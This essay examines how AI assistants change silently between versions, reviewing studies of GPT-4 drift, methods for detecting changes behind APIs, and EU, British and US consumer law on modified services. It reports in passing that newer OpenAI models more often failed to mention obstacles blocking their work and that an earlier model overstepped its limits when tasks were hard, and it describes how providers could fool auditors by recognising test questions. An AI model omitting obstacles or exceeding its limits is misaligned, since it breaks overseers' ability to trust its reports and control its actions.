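In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University identified a more serious problem, which was that all 500 numbers were prime. A model would therefore score 100 per cent by always answering "yes" and zero by always answering "no". When they tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". In their view, both versions were equally bad at the task, and only the habit of guessing had changed.

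Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers to the revised version of their study, published that October. The detailed results give these figures for GPT-4:

| Correct answers | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 prime numbers | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| 500 composite numbers | 70.4% | 99.8% |
| All 1,000 numbers | 84.0% | 51.1% |

The June version called almost every number composite, so it scored about as well as random guessing. But the March version did better on composites than Narayanan and Kapoor's test suggests, probably because their composites were harder. They used products of two primes and left out any number with a factor below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues drew composites at random from a range in which about four in five composites are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The March version may have identified the easy composites and labelled the rest prime.

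Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capabilities from its behaviour. A model acquires its capabilities in its long and expensive initial training, while companies regularly adjust its behaviour through fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples). A model can therefore keep an ability but stop showing it in response to a particular prompt. Some of the revised study's results support this reading. The average answer to the prime-number questions shrank from 638 characters to 4 because the June version did not follow the instruction to think step by step.

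On another task, repeatedly squaring a number's digits and adding the results, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6 per cent in the March version to 35.2 per cent in the June version. Without the step-by-step instruction, the March version scored 27 per cent and the June version 32 per cent. So the June version was no worse at answering directly, but it had largely stopped working through the problem when asked. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) later said in a talk that users needed slightly different prompts to bring out the same ability. The arithmetic results are consistent with that claim but don't test it.

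The programming test is the clearest example of a change that looks good or bad depending on the measure. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4 50 easy exercises, told it to write only code, and submitted its answers to an automatic judge. The share that ran and passed fell from 52 per cent with the earlier version to 10 per cent with the June version. The June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code, which look tidy in a chat window but stop the program from running. When the researchers removed the extra text, the June version's share of correct programs was 70 per cent, up from 52 per cent for the earlier version.

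The June model was better for people who copied code out of a chat window, but it broke products for developers whose software ran the answers automatically. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that it is little comfort to such users that the model still has the ability to write code. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* quotes OpenAI's statement that July that most metrics had improved but "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse". The statement was accurate, but it didn't help developers who needed to know which tasks were affected.

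### Detecting a change from outside

Before blaming an update for a different answer, a tester has to know how much a model's answers vary without one. Chen and colleagues asked the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 the same opinion questions twice. The March version changed 2.8 per cent of its answers, and the June version changed 7 per cent. Between the two versions, 27 per cent of the opinions changed, well beyond what random variation would produce.

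Gao and colleagues turned this kind of comparison into a general test. They send 25 prompts to a trusted copy of a model and to the service they want to check, and collect about ten answers per prompt from each. They score the similarity of two answers by counting the positions where both have the same token, then calculate:

distance = average similarity within the first set + average similarity within the second set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

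If both sets come from the same model, answers from different sets should be as alike as answers from the same set, and the distance should be close to zero. To check whether chance could explain the distance, a tester can shuffle all the answers into two random piles, recalculate the distance and repeat this a thousand times. If fewer than 5 per cent of the shuffles give a distance at least as large as the original, the tester concludes that the models differ.

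In trials with known alterations, such as model weights stored less precisely, the test had a median success rate of 77.4 per cent. Gao and colleagues then checked 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Each check cost less than a dollar.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that the test caught the compression of smaller models less than a fifth of the time. They also trained programs to tell a model's writing from that of its compressed version, but the programs were right about half the time, no better than guessing. This makes auditing harder, but it is mildly reassuring for users, who probably wouldn't notice a difference in style that a trained program can't find.

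Outsiders have no trusted copy of GPT or Claude to use for comparison. This rules out methods such as one that *DiFR* (2025) describes, in which an auditor compares each answer with about a hundred from a model on their own computer. Outsiders can only compare today's answers with ones they saved earlier, so they have to start saving them before the change.

That makes cheap, continuous monitoring valuable. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends a model the single letter "x" and asks for one token in reply. Some providers also return the probabilities of the most likely tokens, on a logarithmic scale. These vary slightly between requests, so the method compares averages. In laboratory trials, it could detect a single step of fine-tuning. At OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year, compared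 with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test.

The researchers monitored 189 endpoints (particular models as offered by particular providers) for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models that other companies were hosting or the developer had published. They found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, where the sample's average rate would have produced about six. This is decent evidence that the monitored OpenAI models stayed fixed, although the researchers counted only large shifts. They asked some providers about the earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply and two wouldn't share details, though one of these, Nebius, said it made changes regularly.

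Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found that only 23 per cent of the endpoints they could reach returned probabilities, so in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* they developed a method that needs only the text. They look for short prompts for which a model is almost equally likely to begin its reply with either of two words. A tiny change to the model then makes one of those words stop appearing. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier text-only tests of similar accuracy.

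Researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in the public changelog of the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. The method works best with the temperature setting at its minimum, so providers that have removed that setting have made their models harder to monitor this way.

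*AgentProv* (2026) applies the same statistics to agents, comparing which tools a model chooses to use. It notes that, with enough samples, any difference in those choices is detectable. That includes differences nobody would care about. In one change that Chauvin and colleagues found in 2025, the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens differed, probably because the host made a superficial change to how it converted tokens into words. Their method could also miss a change users would notice at once, such as much shorter answers, if the first token stayed the same.

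The researchers suggest using their method as an alarm that takes few resources to run and prompts a fuller investigation. The investigator still has to decide what to look for.

### How many prompts it takes

Suppose that a company wants to know whether a new version refuses 3 per cent of prompts where the old one refused 2 per cent. It accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. If the rate really has risen, it wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting this, which statisticians call 80 per cent power. The standard formula gives the number of prompts it needs for each version:

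n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.97) ÷ (0.03 − 0.02)² ≈ 3,800

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the chosen risks of a false alarm and a missed change. The middle bracket measures how much refusals vary by chance. The formula divides by the square of the difference, so smaller changes take many more prompts to detect. Detecting a rise to 2.5 per cent would take nearly 14,000 prompts per version. The prompts also have to be varied, because sending one prompt 3,800 times measures only the response to that prompt.

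A company can run 3,800 prompts in an afternoon. Someone who sends ChatGPT 20 prompts a day would need 190 days with each version to send that many, and neither GPT-5.5 nor GPT-5.6 will have been in ChatGPT that long. After a month with each version, this person could expect about 12 refusals from the old one and 18 from the new, and the same test would have only about a one-in-five chance of detecting the rise. A user who says the model has become stricter may well be right, but can't prove it from experience. Across 100 million prompts, though, the new version would refuse a million more than the old one.

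Averages can also hide a large change for a few people. If one prompt in 28 concerns crime fiction, and the refusal rate for those prompts rises from 2 to 30 per cent while nothing else changes, the overall rate again rises from 2 to 3 per cent. A crime novelist would notice within a few dozen prompts, while most other users would see no difference and might reasonably think the novelist was exaggerating. So complaints are useful even when the company's overall figures look fine.

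Keeman and Keeman compared GPT-4o with newer models, scoring empathy, crisis detection and advice safety separately and also combining six scores into one overall measure of trust. The three models' overall scores were 9.07, 9.14 and 9.20, differences small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.582). If OpenAI had published only the overall scores, it would have reported no change, because the newer models' better crisis detection and weaker advice safety largely cancelled out.

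A company that tests 200 behaviours separately at the 5 per cent significance level should expect about ten false alarms even if nothing has changed. It could list all ten in the release notes and worry users needlessly, or ignore borderline results and miss real changes.

A simple correction divides the 5 per cent threshold by 200, which keeps the chance of any false alarm across all the tests below 5 per cent. To detect the same rise from 2 to 3 per cent, the company would need about 9,900 prompts per behaviour for each version, or almost two million per version across all 200 behaviours. Less strict corrections need fewer prompts but let through more false alarms. A large company can afford to run the prompts for either kind of correction, but it still has to think of the 200 behaviours to test.

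### Three ways to describe a change

Companies already publish comparisons between models. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it described a new test of whether a model oversteps its limits when a task is difficult or impossible. The test was based on an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. Without safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped its limits in 48 per cent of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. But a score of zero doesn't mean that a model never oversteps. A model that passes 100 trials out of 100 could still have a true failure rate as high as 3 per cent.

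OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) is more useful because it includes results that worsened. The new models took fewer improper actions in simulated office work and scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI said that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions. Someone who knows about the problem can, for instance, ask the model to list anything it couldn't open when they delegate work to it. The comparison is less useful to someone who wants to know whether the model will still sound like the one they are used to.

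A company can also publish how it intends its models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec its "formal framework for model behavior". An earlier version was meant to cover every reason OpenAI had for its models to refuse a request, and it described a default style that was warm, empathetic and helpful. Users can cite such a document as a standard when they complain. The Model Spec already discouraged flattery in April 2025, so users could call the GPT-4o update a fault by OpenAI's own rules rather than just a matter of taste.

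But the Model Spec describes an aim, and a model can depart from that aim while the text stays the same. It also doesn't distinguish between two models that OpenAI trains towards the same aim, even if one is chatty and the other curt. The latest revision has made it less useful for measuring change. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, including honesty and care, and removed much of the detailed guidance on style, arguing that more capable models need judgement in situations the instructions don't cover. That may well produce better answers, but "care" is harder to check than a rule about bullet points, and style is what many of GPT-4o's users missed.

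Abraham and Bucknall propose rules for when a provider must disclose a change. European law already attaches duties to "substantial" changes in AI models but rarely says how much a model's behaviour has to change. They would replace such words with three triggers:

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A shift beyond a set threshold on benchmarks, a significant change in refusals on a fixed safety test, or a new dangerous ability | Evaluate the model again in full |
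| Drift | Answers to a large set of prompts move beyond a calibrated threshold | Update its documentation |
| Component | A change to a part such as the system prompt, safety classifiers, routing, tools or the computing power allowed for reasoning | Disclose the change in a log within a fixed period |

The component trigger is the easiest to apply, because the provider doesn't have to measure behaviour. It would have covered ChatGPT's safety routing in September 2025 and the lower reasoning effort in Claude Code in March 2026. It works only if the company knows that it has changed something, so it would not have helped in January 2026, when OpenAI accidentally shortened ChatGPT's Extended thinking time. Most people would also learn very little about the effects of a change from a log entry such as "We edited the system prompt on Thursday."

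The flattering GPT-4o would have been a harder case. OpenAI had retrained the model, which isn't on the list of components, and the new version did well on the company's usual tests, so the capability trigger might not have applied either. The remaining trigger, drift, might have caught the change, depending on whether the prompts included doubtful business plans and people in distress, and on where the threshold was set. Abraham and Bucknall offer their numerical thresholds only as illustrations and leave open which behaviours should count.

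### When the tests become targets

If a law or a company's reputation depends on a set of tests, the company will train its models to do well on them. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge this weakness in their proposal. Training to the tests needn't be dishonest. If a team has to keep a model's refusal rate on a fixed safety test within limits, it will adjust the model to meet them, but the rate may still drift on other prompts.

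Providers could also cheat deliberately. Cai and colleagues describe how a provider could recognise well-known test questions, answer them with the advertised model and answer everything else with a cheaper one. Chauvin and colleagues note that a provider could store its old responses to a monitoring prompt and keep returning them, though this would risk exposure and damage to its reputation. Neither group caught a provider doing this.

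Providers can also make monitoring harder without meaning to. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 requests sent through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. The minimum raised the price of a test designed to use one token, though it didn't apply to requests sent directly to OpenAI. OpenAI may have introduced it for unrelated reasons.

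Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the test questions regularly and letting qualified outsiders use questions that the provider never sees. New questions make it harder to track a model over time, because a lower score may only mean that the questions were harder. Testers can solve this by giving the same new questions to the old and new versions, but only while both are available. Chen and colleagues were able to add composite numbers to their study months later because OpenAI still offered the March and June snapshots. This is a good reason to keep retired models available to auditors.

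Outsiders also need permission to test a model, and most providers' terms could prevent such tests. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause about competing products, and news reports at the time listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. Abraham and Bucknall want the law to protect good-faith tests by researchers and auditors, who might have to publish their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the provider. That seems a modest request, and without this protection the provider remains the main source of evidence about changes to its own models.

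Companies can train a model to do well on a particular test, which is a good reason not to rely on any single published score. It is a weaker reason not to test at all, because a company that trains its model to pass a flattery test will probably end up with one that flatters people less, even if the score exaggerates the improvement.

### Ordinary updates also have unforeseen effects

Microsoft can't describe every effect of a Windows update either, because programs interact with each other, with old hardware and with settings the company has never seen. It didn't foresee that its October 2018 update would delete some users' files. Perhaps updates to models have the same problem to a greater degree.

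Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), who work for the software consultancy Thoughtworks, argue in *AI Assurance* that ordinary testing assumes the same input will always give the same output, whereas a model can give many acceptable answers to one question. A tester therefore can't simply compare an answer with the expected one. But even if a model always gave the same answer to the same prompt, the company couldn't check every prompt.

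A more important difference is that engineers can usually change one part of a program and leave the rest alone. When they break something unexpectedly, they can trace the fault to particular lines of code and repair them. Fine-tuning, however, adjusts weights that a model uses for answers on every subject. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on computer code, their test could also detect a change in how it continued passages from Wikipedia. James Zou, a researcher on the GPT-4 study, told Confino that tuning a model for certain tasks can have "a lot of unintended consequences" for others. OpenAI could soften GPT-4o's flattery with new instructions, but had to withdraw the whole update to remove it properly.

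The difference is large, but it is still one of degree. A change in a model is often easy to describe once someone has found it. A release note such as "GPT-4 now puts formatting marks around code" would have warned the developers whose programs stopped working in June 2023. Companies could also publish the old and new versions' answers to the same 20 everyday prompts. The answers wouldn't be a representative sample, but a reader could judge a change in tone from them faster than from a score.

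Nobody can publish examples for every use, so people with particular needs have to test those themselves. Ten of their own old tasks, rather than 3,800 prompts, are enough to show a large change in how well a model follows their house style or translates contracts the way they like. This works only if they can still run the old model next to the new one.

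## What the law accepts as agreement to a changed service

A customer who reruns ten old tasks and finds that an assistant now handles them worse has evidence that it changed, but may not have a right to object. The company can answer that the customer already consented by accepting terms of use that allow changes.

People subscribe to an AI assistant partly because they expect it to improve, and most would not want to approve every adjustment. The terms are public, and the law generally holds adults to contracts they didn't read.

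### What the terms allow

OpenAI doesn't promise to offer its services "forever or in their current form" in its *Europe Terms of Use*, which also cover Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) apply to customers elsewhere. The version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) for Switzerland and the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) is blunter: "Our Services are novel and will change."

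| Terms | Notice the company promises | Refund for a customer who leaves over a change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Europe | 30 days for changes that seriously harm the user | Usually none after the first 14 days |
| OpenAI, elsewhere | 30 days for price rises and for seriously harmful changes to the terms; unspecified notice before it discontinues a service | None unless the law requires it |
| Anthropic, Europe | 30 days "where feasible" for serious reductions in the service | The unused part of a subscription bought on its website |

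Microsoft's Services Agreement covers many of its consumer products. A copy in ConductAtlas' *Microsoft Services Agreement (Legacy)* (2026) includes the sentence "We may change these Terms at any time" and a promise to tell users. A newer version took effect on 30 September 2026. Strategic Revenue reports that anyone who used the services from that date agreed to it by doing so. Microsoft (2026) notes in its summary of the changes that users can now pause automatic updates to apps from its store.

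These clauses give the customer very little information. OpenAI lists reasons for changing its services, such as legal requirements and safety, but one of them is "Changes we make in the usual course of developing our Services". That could cover a new font or the removal of a model someone has used every day for a year.

Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Terms of (Ab)Use*, read the terms of six assistants as they stood on 6 November 2025: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek and Mistral's Le Chat. None of the terms clearly described the features a customer would get, and all six companies reserved the right to change the service without prior notice. The finding about notice is slightly too broad, because Anthropic promised notice of serious reductions where feasible. The study also left out advertising and help pages, where companies describe their products in more detail.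 But a customer who had only the contract would not know which features they were getting or which might change.

The companies answer that customers can cancel. This argument has some force, because a monthly subscriber risks little by trying a product, and the possibility of cancellations gives the company a reason to be careful. Some Claude Code customers did leave in the spring of 2026.

But cancelling doesn't bring back the old version, and a customer who moves to a competitor will probably have to accept a similar clause there. The argument also assumes that people who stay have decided to, but someone who keeps using ChatGPT after a silent update may not have noticed it.

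European consumers can also withdraw from most online contracts within 14 days. In a case the Austrian consumer association VKI won against the broadcaster Sky, the European Court of Justice held that subscribers to a streaming service keep this right after they start watching (VKI, *EuGH-Urteil*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic already allow new European subscribers to withdraw after using the product. The right helps people who dislike what they bought, but most model changes come long after the first two weeks.

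### The conditions in Article 19

EU law does not leave the matter to the contract. Article 19 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019) applies to digital services that a company supplies over a period of time. The company must keep such a service "in conformity", meaning up to the standard that the contract and the law require. It may make changes beyond that only if it meets these conditions:

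1. The contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it.
2. The customer pays nothing extra.
3. The company informs the customer of the change clearly and comprehensibly.
4. If the change harms the customer's access to the service or use of it, and the harm is more than minor, the company gives reasonable advance notice in a form the customer can keep, such as an email. The notice has to explain what will change, when, and what the customer can do about it.

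A customer who suffers more than minor harm from a change can end the contract free of charge within 30 days of being informed about the change or of it taking effect, whichever is later. The company must then refund what the customer has paid for the remaining time. The right to leave doesn't apply if the company lets the customer keep the unmodified service at no extra cost and that version still meets the requirements of the contract and the law.

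A company can't use its terms to take these rights away. Under DeepSeek's terms, only Chinese law applies, wherever the customer lives, and Pandit and colleagues consider that clause unfair under EU law. ECC Finland's *Digital content and services* explains that the Directive leaves compensation for other losses to each country. A novelist who lost weeks of work because of a change would therefore have to claim compensation under national law.

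### Free services and security updates

The Directive covers paid services, as well as free ones if the customer provides personal data and the company uses it for more than supplying the service or meeting legal requirements. OpenAI can use people's conversations to improve its models unless they opt out, so free ChatGPT is probably covered, at least for users who haven't. Free users have no subscription fee to get back, so the company's duty to inform them matters more than their right to leave.

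Updates that keep a service in conformity, including security updates, fall outside Article 19. Article 8 requires the company to supply them and tell the customer about them. Customers can decline an update to software on their own device. But if they don't install it within a reasonable time, the company is generally not liable for faults caused only by the missing update, provided it warned them of the consequences.

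EU law makes roughly the distinction between repairs and new functions that many Windows users wanted. This distinction is harder to apply to an assistant that runs on the company's computers, where the customer has nothing to install or decline. When OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, it could have argued that the rollback restored conformity and so did not need to meet the conditions of Article 19.

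### Applying the conditions to GPT-4o and to a change in tone

OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Suppose also that a company retrains its model to be less warm and tells nobody. The table applies Article 19 to a paying European customer in each case. The answers are an interpretation of the Directive's text, not court findings.

| Condition | Retirement of GPT-4o | Undisclosed change in tone |
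|---|---|---|
| Is it a modification of the service? | Yes | Uncertain |
| Does the contract give a valid reason? | Probably | Probably |
| Is there no extra cost? | Yes | Yes |
| Did the company inform customers clearly? | Of the model and the date, yes | No |
| Is the harm more than minor? | Uncertain | Uncertain, and hard to prove |
| If so, did customers get advance notice? | 15 days | No |
| If so, how long can they leave free of charge? | Until 15 March 2026 | Perhaps until 30 days after the company tells them |
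| Could they keep the old version at no extra cost? | No | No |

OpenAI said that few people still used GPT-4o and that retiring it let the company concentrate on its more popular models. This is probably a valid reason, since the Directive's preamble gives examples such as adapting a service to a new technical environment and "other important operational reasons". But the contract has to provide the reason, and "the usual course of developing our Services" might be too broad for a court to accept.

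EU law on unfair contract terms raises a similar doubt. It treats clauses that let a company change a service "unilaterally without a valid reason" as potentially unfair. Pandit and colleagues argue that a reason should count as valid only if the change is meant to benefit consumers or actually does, and the company tells them about it. ChatGPT's customers as a whole may have benefited from GPT-4o's retirement, but most of the people who still chose it every day probably did not.

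The most uncertain legal question about the retirement is whether it harmed users. According to the Directive's preamble, courts should assess harm objectively, considering the nature and purpose of the service and the features that are normal for services of its type. This favours OpenAI, because ChatGPT could still write, translate and answer questions, and its newer models did many of these things better. A person who had lost a companion would have to show that a particular personality was one of the main features of a general assistant.

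A translator who had spent weeks adjusting prompts to GPT-4o would have a somewhat better case, because losing the model affected ordinary work. Both could also cite OpenAI's reasons for bringing the model back in 2025, but a court could reasonably decide either way.

If the harm was more than minor, 15 days may not have been reasonable notice. OpenAI now promises its European customers at least 30 days' notice of changes that "materially adversely impact" them. If that promise already applied in January 2026, OpenAI either broke it or believed that losing GPT-4o would not seriously harm them. More than minor harm would also have required OpenAI to send customers a notice they could keep and tell them about their right to leave, so an announcement on a website wouldn't have been enough.

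When OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers in August 2025, it met the exception for companies that keep the old version available. In February 2026 it no longer met that exception, at least for individual subscribers. They could have bought developer access, but they would have had to pay extra and would have received only older versions of the model.

Even a subscriber who won could expect little money back, about €10 if they had paid €20 for a month and left halfway through. Article 19 lets people end the contract, but most who protested wanted access to the model.

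### When a company changes the tone and tells nobody

The duty to inform customers applies to every modification of the service, however small. A company that doesn't disclose a change in tone therefore appears to break the rule, without anyone having to prove harm, but only if the change counts as a modification. *Modifications on the digital content or digital service by the trader* (2021) sets out to answer what counts as one, among other questions.

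Deliberately retraining or replacing the model is probably a modification of the service, since the model does most of what the customer pays for. A company could argue that ChatGPT is a service that produces varied answers, and that slightly less warm answers are still the same service. It could add that if every small adjustment were a modification, customers would get a stream of notices they'd never read. It is less clear whether a new sentence in the system prompt should count as a modification.

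Customers would also have to show more than minor harm before they could end the contract under Article 19, and "less warm" is hard to measure. If they could show it, the 30-day deadline might help them. It runs from the day they are informed or the day of the change, whichever is later, so it may never begin if the company never informs them. A court might instead count from the change itself, but that would reward the company for not informing its customers.

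Some undisclosed changes are better treated as defects. When server faults at Anthropic made Claude's answers worse in 2025, nobody had decided to modify the service. Customers would then rely on the conformity rules, which let them ask the company to fix the service and, in some cases, get a price reduction. The service must have the qualities that are normal for its type and that customers can reasonably expect, and a court must consider the company's public statements when judging this. A customer could therefore have cited OpenAI's Model Spec as evidence that the flattering GPT-4o update was defective.

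If a fault appears while the company is supplying a continuous service, the company generally has to prove that the service conformed to the contract. This helps customers, who can't inspect the servers. But they would still have to show that something was wrong with an AI assistant's answers, which might require testing that few people do.

### Adverts on Prime Video

German courts have disagreed about a similar problem in a dispute over Amazon's streaming service. In January 2024 Amazon emailed its Prime customers that films and series on Prime Video would carry some adverts from 5 February. The price stayed at €8.99 a month, and customers could avoid the new adverts by paying another €2.99. Those who didn't pay also lost the best picture and sound quality, as well as "Watch Party", a function for watching with people elsewhere.

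A federation of consumer organisations sued Amazon over its email to customers about new adverts, and won in Munich's regional court in December 2025. The court held in *Irreführung durch unwahre Angaben bei Änderung des Angebots beim Umfang der Werbeausstrahlung* (LG München I, 2025) that Amazon needed its customers' consent and had misled them by implying that it didn't. The judges relied partly on the email, which repeatedly called the new adverts a change. They also noted that avoiding the adverts cost almost a third of the subscription price. The court ordered Amazon to send customers a correction, but the judgment was not final.

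About 180,000 people had registered for a separate damages claim over the same adverts, but the Bavarian Supreme Court rejected it in July 2026. The ruling, *Erfolglose Klage einer Verbraucherzentrale gegen Streaming-Inhalte mit neuen Werbeformaten und Qualitätseinbußen* (BayObLG, 2026), depended on what Amazon had promised. The terms for Prime Video didn't rule out adverts, never mentioned Watch Party and expressly gave no guarantee of picture quality. Amazon did promise no adverts in the terms for its music service, so the court saw no reason to think that the company had left that promise out of the video terms by accident.

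The BayObLG held that Amazon did not have to keep showing films without interruptions just because it had done so for years. It reasoned that otherwise whatever a company did in practice would become a legal duty. That concern is fair, because such a rule would make companies reluctant to offer anything extra. But the court's reasoning also rewards companies for promising as little as possible, and Pandit and colleagues describe the terms of AI assistants as doing exactly that.

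Under the Bavarian court's approach, a ChatGPT subscriber would need to find a promise that the plan included GPT-4o. OpenAI says in its European terms that it will make the benefits of a paid plan clear before purchase, so a sales page that listed GPT-4o could matter more than the terms themselves. The regional court gave more weight to what customers had been getting. That would help GPT-4o's users, although OpenAI never set a separate price for keeping the model, whereas Amazon set one for avoiding adverts.

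Neither ruling settles how Article 19 applies to an AI assistant. The LG München I held that the German version of the article did not apply to Prime Video, because it covers only the continuous supply of a digital product. That reading is hard to reconcile with the Directive, which refers to services made accessible "over a period of time". A ChatGPT subscription seems to fit that description easily.

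### Britain

Britain left the EU before member states had to apply the Directive. Its Consumer Rights Act 2015 lets companies improve digital content and add features, as long as the modified product is still of satisfactory quality, fit for its purpose and as described. If a change makes the product worse for a customer but it still meets these standards, the customer has no equivalent right to leave. The standards generally protect only people who have paid, so free users have less protection than they would in the EU. It's unclear whether a hosted assistant is digital content under the Act or a service, for which the company's main duty is to use reasonable care and skill.

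A British subscriber who missed GPT-4o would have trouble making a legal claim, because its successors were surely satisfactory by any ordinary standard. OpenAI's contractual promise of 30 days' notice may be more useful, since it also covers British customers.

The law firm TLT's *CMA launches consumer protection investigation into Microsoft 365 subscriptions* (2026) advises companies to prepare for the British subscription rules due in spring 2027 by explaining clearly what a subscription includes, sending reminders before renewal and making it easy to cancel. Reminders would give people regular chances to reconsider, but people wouldn't necessarily learn from them that the model had changed since the previous reminder.

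The British case against Microsoft over Copilot is similarly limited as a precedent. It centres on customers' options and prices, as Bristows' *Microsoft, Copilot and subscription transparency* explains, but when OpenAI replaces a model, the price usually stays the same and the customer has no older plan to choose.

### The United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 19, so American customers depend more on the contract and on general laws against unfair or deceptive practices. In its terms for American customers, OpenAI promises advance notice of price increases, seriously harmful changes to the terms, and the end of a service. It does not promise notice if a model gets worse while the price and terms stay the same. OpenAI also promises refunds for prepaid, unused services that it discontinues, but it would presumably argue that the service is ChatGPT, not an individual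 model.

Continued use doesn't always count as agreement in American law. In 2007 a federal appeals court held that a telephone company could not bind a customer to new terms it had merely posted on its website. That ruling was about a changed contract, so it would be less useful to a customer whose contract allowed the service to change from the start.

The terms also make it difficult to bring a claim. Unless customers opt out within 30 days of opening an account, they have to take most disputes to a private arbitrator and can't join a class action. If 25 or more people with the same or similar lawyers bring similar claims, the arbitration service hears them in batches of up to 50, so claims from a thousand former GPT-4o users would need at least 20 batches.

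Customers can still go to small-claims court, as Teri Goldstein did over the Windows 10 upgrade. But OpenAI limits its liability to $100 or what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. For someone who pays $20 a month, that is at most $240, compared with the $10,000 Goldstein won. The limit applies only as far as the law allows, but it would discourage many people from filing a claim.

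American authorities act against companies that make subscriptions hard to cancel. TLT notes that Adobe agreed to pay $150 million to settle the Justice Department's claims about its cancellation fees. Such enforcement helps people who want to cancel, but it doesn't require companies to tell remaining subscribers what has changed.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

Any stronger right in Europe would have to come from the EU. The European Parliament and Council fully harmonised the rules on modifying digital services, so a national parliament can't give its citizens 60 days to leave or a right to keep an old model.

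In 2025 the European Commission consulted the public on a Digital Fairness Act, which would update EU consumer law. Pandit and colleagues submitted early findings, and in the spring of 2026 they expected further stages later that year. They want companies to describe the features, quality and stability of their AI services, and lawmakers to consider adding to the list of unfair terms and practices. Customers could then compare a changed service with its description, which courts could enforce.

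The Act could also define any replacement of the model behind a consumer product as a modification. Companies would then have to tell customers about each replacement, and courts would only have to decide how much harm it had done. Smaller changes would still need a threshold, such as the disclosure triggers that Abraham and Bucknall propose. A separate right to keep using an old model for a few months would do more to help people in the middle of a project, but would cost companies more than a notice or a refund.
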